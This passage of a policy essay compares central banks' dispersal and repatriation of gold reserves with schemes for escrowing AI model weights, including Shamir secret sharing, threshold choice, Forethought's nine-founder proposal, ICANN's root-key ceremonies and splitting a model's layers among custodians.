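The argument has some force because so many customers are watching, but a weight custodian might have only two or three depositors to lose. Nagel himself made the opposite case in October 2026, according to Kitco News' *LBMA 2026* (2026), saying that sanctions can freeze foreign securities and deposits but not gold held at home. The €146 billion of German gold in New York lacks that protection.

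The Dutch central bank, DNB, once had 51% of its gold in the United States and only 11% at home. In November 2014 it announced that it had moved 122.5 tonnes from New York to Amsterdam, which left 31% in each city, according to Central Banking's *Netherlands Bank moves 122.5 tonnes of gold from New York to Amsterdam*. This repatriation also spread the gold more evenly, because the home vault had held so little.

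Between March and August 2026 DNB moved another 86 tonnes out of New York and Ottawa, this time to London. The share at home stayed at 30.8%. DNB (2026) cited geopolitical unrest and said that a more balanced distribution spreads the risks. The move helps against some risks but not others. The largest share in any one vault rose slightly, from 31.3% in New York to 32.1% in London, so the Dutch are no better protected against a robbery. But the share in North America fell from 51% to 37%, which would help in a quarrel with Washington that also affected Canada. Whoever chooses vaults for weights also has to consider which risks spreading them would reduce, since three vaults in countries that would all give in to the same government offer little more protection from that government than one.

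To move gold from New York to London, the Dutch central bank (DNB) sold about 59 tonnes in New York and bought the same amount in London. It shipped another 27 tonnes to the Netherlands and sent a similar quantity of better bars from there to London. It used both methods partly to gain practice, in case a crisis made one of them impossible. France had just sold 129 tonnes in New York and bought replacements in Europe. It now keeps all its gold at home, according to the Financial Times' *Central banks repatriate gold as global insecurity rises*. Selling in one city and buying in another works for gold because one good bar can replace any other, but a beneficiary shut out of a vault can't buy another copy of a closed model on the open market.

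Poland has combined the two approaches. In 2019 it brought 100 tonnes home from the Bank of England, but left more than half of its gold in London. It has bought heavily since, and had 632 tonnes by the end of June 2026, according to the World Gold Council's *Central Banks*. Kitco News reported that Tomasz Malkowski, who manages gold trading at the Polish central bank, named geopolitical uncertainty as the bank's main concern and pointed to the war in neighbouring Ukraine. A country that fears invasion has good reason to keep some of its gold at home and some far away.

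India has mostly been moving its gold home, and has done so faster since 2023. Its domestic stock rose from about 301 tonnes in March 2023 to about 576 tonnes in September 2025, or from 38% of its gold to 65%. Most of the rest was with the Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements. In 2024 Shaktikanta Das, then governor of India's central bank, said that the country had enough storage space and that nobody should read more into the move. Many observers suspect that the freezing of Russia's reserves in 2022 was a bigger reason. Both explanations could be true, and a central bank has little reason to publicly criticize a custodian that still holds some of its gold.

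Venezuela brought home 160 tonnes of gold in 2011 and 2012, according to Ma, but kept some in London. After Britain stopped recognising Nicolás Maduro as president in 2019, his central bank could not withdraw the roughly 31 tonnes it had at the Bank of England, though it could still use the gold in Caracas.

### The Belgian gold

Belgium dispersed its gold before the Second World War, but one of its custodians gave a large part of it to Germany. Before the German invasion of May 1940, the Belgian central bank had divided most of its gold among Britain, North America and France. France held about 200 tonnes, roughly a third of the total. As the German army advanced, the French navy took this gold to Dakar in West Africa, and the French then moved it several hundred kilometres inland.

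The German army could not reach the gold there, but by October 1940 the French government was based in Vichy and cooperating with Germany. Under German pressure, it agreed to deliver the gold to the Reichsbank, supposedly for safekeeping on Belgium's behalf, though the Belgian central bank refused to accept the arrangement. Trains, trucks, boats and camels carried the gold back across the Sahara, and the last of it reached Berlin in 1942. Germany melted down the gold and spent much of it.

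The Bank of France kept Belgium's gold safe from theft, but the French government gave it to Germany. Dispersal limited the loss, because the Belgian gold in Britain and North America stayed out of German hands. The Belgians also put pressure on the Bank of France by suing in New York for the bank's own gold there. After the liberation of Paris, France replaced the missing 200 tonnes from its own reserves.

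Neither remedy would have worked for weights. If the boxes in Africa had contained a copy of a model, Germany would have obtained the whole model, however well the British and Americans guarded their copies, and a new copy from France would not have changed that.

### What central banks report

The World Gold Council, which represents the mining industry, asks central banks each year where they keep their gold. In 2026, 76 of them answered, 18 in advanced economies and 58 in emerging or developing ones, according to its *Strategic considerations in gold reserves management* (2026). Its *Technical and operational considerations of gold reserves management* (2026) reports that 57% used the Bank of England, the most popular vault, and 49% kept at least part of their gold at home.

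Both figures are lower than in 2025, and so are the figures for New York and Switzerland in Miningmx's *Central banks likely to increase gold reserves in next 12 months* (2026). But the share of central banks that declined to answer the question rose from 8% to 20%. The last two columns below exclude those banks.

| Where respondents keep gold | 2025 | 2026 | 2025, of those who answered | 2026, of those who answered |
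|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 64% | 57% | 70% | 71% |
| At home | 59% | 49% | 64% | 61% |
| Federal Reserve Bank of New York | 17% | 14% | 18% | 18% |
| Swiss National Bank | 12% | 6% | 13% | 8% |

Most of the apparent retreat from London and New York disappears. The Swiss figure still falls, but the drop is a handful of banks and could have many causes. BullionVault (2026), a gold dealer, also doubted headlines that central banks were leaving London, and dated the real outflows to around 2022.

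In 2026, 10% of respondents said they had diversified their foreign storage in the past year, up from 2%, and 9% had increased storage at home, up from 5%. Another 9% planned to diversify abroad in the coming year, and 7% planned to store more at home. By these answers, dispersal is now at least as popular as repatriation, though the sample is small: 10% of the 76 respondents is about eight central banks.

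The percentages also give every bank equal weight, so a bank with one tonne in London counts as much as Germany does with 404. About half of the invited central banks took part, according to the blog Woily (2026), and those that moved gold for sensitive reasons may have been the least willing to reply. The World Gold Council did not ask where repatriated gold had come from, according to Kitco News' *More central banks signal plans to increase gold holdings, WGC survey shows* (2026), so the answers can't show that banks are moving gold out of the United States in particular. They also can't show that dispersal works when a custodian refuses to release gold, since few of these banks have ever been refused. The Belgian and Venezuelan cases are better evidence of that.

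### Bars and copies

A central bank that divides its gold equally among three vaults will lose a third of it if one vault fails. Dispersal doesn't reduce the average loss, though. If each vault has an independent 10% chance of refusing to return the gold, the owner can expect to lose 10% on average whether it uses one vault or three. With three, the owner is more likely to lose something (27% instead of 10%) but much less likely to lose everything (0.1% instead of 10%).

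Weights differ from gold because each vault can hold a full copy. The beneficiary can get the whole model from one of three vaults even if the operators of the other two refuse to release it, but a thief also needs to break into only one. The table assumes that each vault's operator has a 10% chance of withholding the weights when the beneficiary needs them, that each vault has a 1% chance per year of losing a copy to a thief, and that the vaults fail independently.

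| Vaults with a full copy | Chance that all withhold | Chance of at least one theft in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 18% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 39% |

Adding a second vault brings most of the benefit. Going from three vaults to five removes an already tiny risk of withholding but adds 13 percentage points to the risk of theft. A depositor would have good reason to refuse more than two or three full copies, and might refuse even a second.

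The estimates of withholding risk are also too low if one government can put pressure on every host. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it could make them all withhold at once. The risk of withholding then can't fall below 5%, however many vaults there are, while each new vault still gives thieves another target. Two vaults in countries with different allies, suppliers and banks would probably serve a beneficiary better than five in the European Union.

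Copies of model weights are easier to move and check than gold bars. The Bundesbank needed more than four years to move its gold, while a courier can carry a model in a day. The Bundesbank also had to inspect each bar, because finding one bar genuine didn't show that the next one was. With weights, one vault can run the full test and the others can check that their files have the same fingerprint, so only one custodian has to decrypt the model. But every vault needs every update. With three vaults and quarterly updates, that means twelve deliveries a year, each of which might need an export licence.

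If a vault misses an update, the error may go unnoticed until the release, when the beneficiary discovers that the only vault willing to help has an outdated model. The vaults should therefore compare fingerprints of their copies after each update and report any difference to the beneficiary.

Storing full copies in several countries makes sense when the beneficiary mainly fears that a custodian will refuse to release the weights, and when theft of the model would do limited harm. If a stolen model could do serious damage, the custodians could store only encrypted copies and divide the key among themselves.

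## Splitting the key among several custodians

Secret sharing divides a key into n shares with a threshold of t, so that any t shares unlock the weights and fewer than t reveal nothing about the key. If the key were instead cut into five pieces for five custodians, all five would have to cooperate to unlock the weights, and each would know part of the key.

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock a cabinet so that any six of them, but no fewer, can open it. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks and each scientist would need 252 keys. Shamir's method uses school algebra instead.

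### How secret sharing works

Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three custodians should be able to recover it. The person setting up the scheme picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x, whose height at x = 0 is the secret. Custodians A, B and C receive the heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of them can recover the secret because two points determine a straight line.

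To hide the secret completely, the arithmetic has to wrap around at a prime number, like the hours on a clock. If it wraps around at 11, the number after 10 is 0, so the three shares become 10, 2 and 5.

When A and B combine their shares, they see the line go from 10 to 2 in one step, which on this clock is a slope of 3. Going back one step from A's 10 gives the secret, 7. A alone doesn't know the slope. A slope of 3 would make the secret 7, a slope of 4 would make it 6, and each of the eleven possible slopes gives a different answer. All eleven are equally likely, so A's share doesn't help A guess the secret.

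A threshold of three works the same way with a parabola, because three points determine a parabola. A real key is a much larger number and needs a much larger prime, but a computer can still do the arithmetic almost instantly.

### The encrypted file

In an escrow, the depositor would encrypt the weights, store the encrypted file in several countries and give each custodian one key share. Extra copies of the encrypted file would add little risk, unlike extra copies of the unencrypted weights.

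The beneficiary could even keep the encrypted file in its own country from the start. No host state could then stop the file at the border, and a release would only require t custodians to send their shares. The depositor may not want the beneficiary to hold the file, because anyone who later collected t shares could open it. But by then the model might be too old to be worth much.

Export law is still an obstacle. The American exception for encrypted files would probably not apply if foreign custodians together held enough shares to decrypt the deposit. In that case, the depositor would need an export licence before handing out the shares.

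### Choosing the threshold

Suppose there are five independent custodians, each with a 5% chance of wrongly giving up its share during the agreement and a 20% chance of wrongly withholding it when the beneficiary makes a valid request. These figures are only illustrative, though withholding is probably the more likely failure.

| Shares needed | Chance of wrongful release | Chance of wrongful withholding |
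|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | near 0 | 67% |

With five custodians and a threshold of three, a wrongful release requires at least three custodians to give up their shares. If each independently has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance of a wrongful release is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵, or about 0.12%. Blocking a rightful release also takes at least three custodians, because the other two cannot unlock the file. If each has a 20% chance of withholding its share, the same formula gives a 5.8% chance that the release is blocked.

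Raising the threshold from two to three lowers the risk of wrongful release by 2.1 percentage points and raises the risk of wrongful withholding by 5.1 points. But custodians can only withhold wrongly if a cutoff happens. If a cutoff has a 25% chance of happening, the added withholding risk is about 1.3 points, and three is the better threshold unless a wrongful withholding would be more than about 1.7 times as harmful as a wrongful release. A threshold of four would make sense only if a wrongful release were about 45 times as harmful as a wrongful withholding.

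Requiring every share is dangerous even if all the custodians are honest, because any custodian, even a professional cryptographer, can lose a share. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research held an online election in which three trustees each had part of the decryption key. Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* recounts that one trustee lost his part, so nobody could decrypt the result and the association had to void the election. It then switched to requiring only two of the three parts, according to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025).

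### When custodians fail together

The table assumes that custodians fail independently, which they may not. Suppose one power has a 10% chance of blocking three of the five at once, perhaps through sanctions or a shared supplier. The other two cannot meet a threshold of three, so the release fails. In the remaining 90% of cases, the original 5.8% risk applies, so the total risk is about 15%. At a threshold of two, the withholding risk would rise only from 0.7% to about 4%, because the two remaining custodians could still release the weights.

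Pressure can also force a release. If the same power had a 1% chance of extracting three shares, the risk of wrongful release at a threshold of three would rise from 0.12% to about 1.1%.

If any one government could control at most b of the n custodians, the threshold should be greater than b, so that no government can unlock the weights alone, and no greater than n − b, so that none can block a release. With five custodians and a government that controls two, only a threshold of three works. If it controls three, no threshold works, and the escrow needs at least seven custodians. With seven, the threshold must be four.

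As with vaults, whether custodians share allies, suppliers or funders therefore matters more than how many countries they are in. If one of the five custodians is in the depositor's country and is certain to withhold its share in a cutoff by that country's government, the chance of being unable to recover the key when three shares are needed rises from 5.8% to 18%.

Custodians also stop being independent if they all obey the same panel. If the panel has a 1% chance of wrongly ordering a release and every custodian complies, the risk of wrongful release cannot fall below 1%, however many shares are needed to rebuild the key. The agreement could require each custodian to confirm one easily checked fact before sending its share, such as whether the service has stopped. A broader check would encourage each custodian to decide the case again.

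### Forethought's nine founders

Forethought proposes an international AI project that would distribute parts of the encrypted weights to its nine founding members. Nobody could decrypt the weights unless two thirds of the founders agreed. A footnote to the newsletter version of the proposal, *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests Shamir's secret sharing "or a similar method".

Under this rule, any six of the nine members could unlock the weights, even if the United States refused. But the project's voting rule gives the United States a veto over releasing them. The proposal does not specify which rule would prevail. Six members who unlocked the weights despite an American veto would be breaking the treaty, but the United States could not stop them by withholding its share. A state that feared an American cutoff would get more protection from the key shares than from its vote.

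That protection has limits, because any four founders could block the unlocking. The United States would need three partners to do this, and Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand all belong with it to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Even without coordination, if the United States withheld its share and each of the other eight founders had an independent 20% chance of doing the same, the unlocking would fail about 20% of the time. Changing the threshold would not remove the problem, because the five alliance members outnumber the other four founders. At any threshold, they could either unlock the weights by themselves or stop the others from doing so.

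Splitting the key also protects only the stored copy. A model has to be decrypted to run on ordinary machines, and half of the project's computing power would be in the United States. Forethought would therefore give the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches for the data centres. In another footnote, it concedes that the United States might not accept this, and suggests that each founder could instead own a fraction of the chips and be able to destroy them. Either measure could stop a government that seized the model, but neither would give a working model to a member that had lost access.

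### ICANN's key ceremonies

ICANN has used split control since 2010 to guard its root key. This key signs the records at the top of the internet's address system so computers can check that the addresses they receive are genuine. The devices that hold the key never connect to a network and can automatically destroy it if someone tampers with them, according to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025).

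Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), activating a device takes three of seven outsiders called crypto officers, and each of the two vaults has its own seven. Seven more people hold shares of a key that unlocks the backups, and five of them would have to come if the devices failed. Nobody affiliated with ICANN, its operating company PTI or the registry company Verisign may serve. The 21 people now in these roles come from 17 countries, according to IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*.

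They normally meet four times a year, producing three months of signatures each time. Foley (2025), who manages the keys, scheduled the 61st ceremony for 30 April 2026. ICANN also completed a switch to a new root key on 11 October 2026 and plans to revoke the old one in January, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026).

The DNS root key is good evidence that people from many countries can control a key together for years. It is much weaker evidence that they could defy the host state, because both vaults are in the United States, in California and Virginia. The crypto officers' credentials stay in deposit boxes inside the vault. The officers carry the keys to those boxes, and the published policy includes the PIN that all the smartcards use. Davies's *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity* describes how a lock failed in February 2020 and technicians needed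 about 20 hours to drill open a safe. A government that occupied the building could also drill its way in. The recovery shareholders are a better model for an escrow because they keep their cards elsewhere.

The host country could also keep the key holders out. IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* requires them to be ready to travel to an emergency ceremony at 48 to 72 hours' notice, with an American visa if they need one. Only one of the fourteen crypto officers is listed as American, so the United States could prevent a ceremony by refusing visas. Custodians of model weights should therefore be able to send their key shares from home.

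In 2008 Verisign proposed a more dispersed system than ICANN's, with the key split among several organisations, according to the Internet Governance Project. ICANN's *IANA Naming Function Contract* (2016) requires the operator to be American and to keep its primary systems in the United States. Hawker's *DNSSEC Root Key Signing Key (KSK) for the Domain Name System* (2025) called for moving one vault to a country such as Singapore or Switzerland. Davies, who runs PTI, had already said that adding vaults would mean more places to defend, more staff, and longer gaps between visits, during which equipment could decay or an intruder could work unnoticed.

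The pandemic showed how a single event can stop key holders in distant places from meeting. Four holders gave their credentials to ICANN staff for the April 2020 key signing ceremony. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains that the credentials went separately to different employees and that ICANN streamed the ceremony online. The seven people on site produced nine months of signatures so nobody would have to meet again that year.

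This was a sensible response to an emergency, but activation takes only three credentials, so one organisation's employees temporarily had enough to use the key. An escrow agreement should specify in advance who can stand in for an absent custodian, and prevent any one organisation from collecting t shares.

### Who reassembles the key

Shamir imagined a device that takes in the shares, builds a temporary copy of the key, uses it and destroys it. The device contains no secrets between uses, so anyone may inspect it.

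The beneficiary can run this device during a release. Each custodian would encrypt its share so that only the beneficiary could read it, then send it directly, leaving no central office for a government to raid. But the custodians would have to verify the beneficiary's own encryption key in advance, because an impostor could otherwise collect the shares during the confusion of a cutoff.

If one of three shares is false, they produce a useless key, and the beneficiary can't tell who sent the false one. But if the beneficiary has received five shares, it can try all ten groups of three until one opens the file, which works as long as three shares are genuine. The depositor could also have handed out bad shares at the beginning, so the custodians should test them when they accept the deposit.

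Tests are harder to arrange than releases because nobody should have the key after a test. The custodians could send their shares to an enclave that runs the agreed test program and then erases everything, but each test would create another opportunity for theft.

The cryptographers' election used a technique in which each trustee does part of the decryption with their own share, so nobody ever assembles the master key. An escrow could encrypt each version of the model with a fresh key and encrypt those keys with one master key. Opening one version would then reveal nothing about the others, and the custodians could keep the same shares when a new version arrived.

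### Replacing a custodian

Any long agreement will outlast some of its custodians. Only four of ICANN's original 21 holders still serve after sixteen years. Its recovery shareholders must prove every year that they still have their cards, and they hand the cards to their successors at a ceremony. A weight escrow needs the same yearly check, because custodians could lose shares one by one without anyone noticing until too few remained.

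An institution that leaves on bad terms may keep a copy of its share. Shamir proposed drawing a new random curve through the same secret and giving everyone a new share. Old shares don't work with new ones, so a thief who stole one share before the change and another after it can't combine them. However, the old shares still work with each other, so if three of five custodians kept theirs, they could still recover the key.

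After a custodian leaves, the escrow can limit this danger by encrypting later updates under a new master key. Former custodians could then open only old versions. But the depositor has to cooperate, and it might stop in a dispute. The agreement should therefore also let the remaining custodians issue new shares among themselves, which later forms of secret sharing allow without reassembling the key.

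### After the release

Once the beneficiary has decrypted the model, the threshold no longer protects it, because a thief can steal the weights from the beneficiary's data centre. If three beneficiaries received the weights and each had an independent 5% chance per year of having them stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be about 14%.

The custodians could require each beneficiary to meet a security standard, but they should inspect its premises before any cutoff. Otherwise, a custodian that wanted to please the depositor's government could find a fault during the emergency and use it as an excuse to withhold its share of the key.

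The beneficiary also needs chips to run the model. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%. A state needs only a tiny fraction of the world's total to run one model for its hospitals and ministries, but many states would have to rent the machines abroad. If they rented from an American company, the order that cut off the model could also cut off the machines. The escrow agreement should name the data centre that each beneficiary will use.

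### Running a model that nobody holds

Custodians could run the model together instead of giving the beneficiary the weights. A language model processes text in layers, so each custodian could hold a block of layers and pass its results to the next, without any custodian having the whole model.

An attacker might still collect the blocks one at a time. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing the blocks continually so that blocks taken at different times don't work together. In a simplified version, one block multiplies its results by 5 and the next divides them by 5, which leaves the final answer unchanged. Later the two blocks switch to 15. An attacker who combines the old version of one block with the new version of the other gets results that are wrong by a factor of three. The real method uses random matrices, which are far harder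 to guess.

Long and colleagues found that a change every 30 seconds increased response time by 3% and memory use by 10%. An attacker who tried to repair mismatched blocks by further training needed at least 60% as much text as training from scratch. But they tested only models with about half a billion and one billion parameters, a tiny fraction of Kimi K3's size. They consider purely cryptographic protection too expensive at large scale.

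They also assume that an attacker controls only a small fraction of a large network. In an escrow with five custodians, each would control a fifth of the network. If custodians conspired to copy their blocks at the same moment, the copies would fit together perfectly. If each custodian held one block, all five would have to cooperate continuously, so any one of them could end the service.

Giving each block to two custodians would let the service survive the loss of any one of them. The five custodians could be arranged in a circle, with each holding its own block and the next custodian's. Losing two adjacent custodians would still stop the service, and some groups of three could put together the whole model. Every custodian would need a data centre, and any custodian that held the first layers could read the beneficiary's requests.
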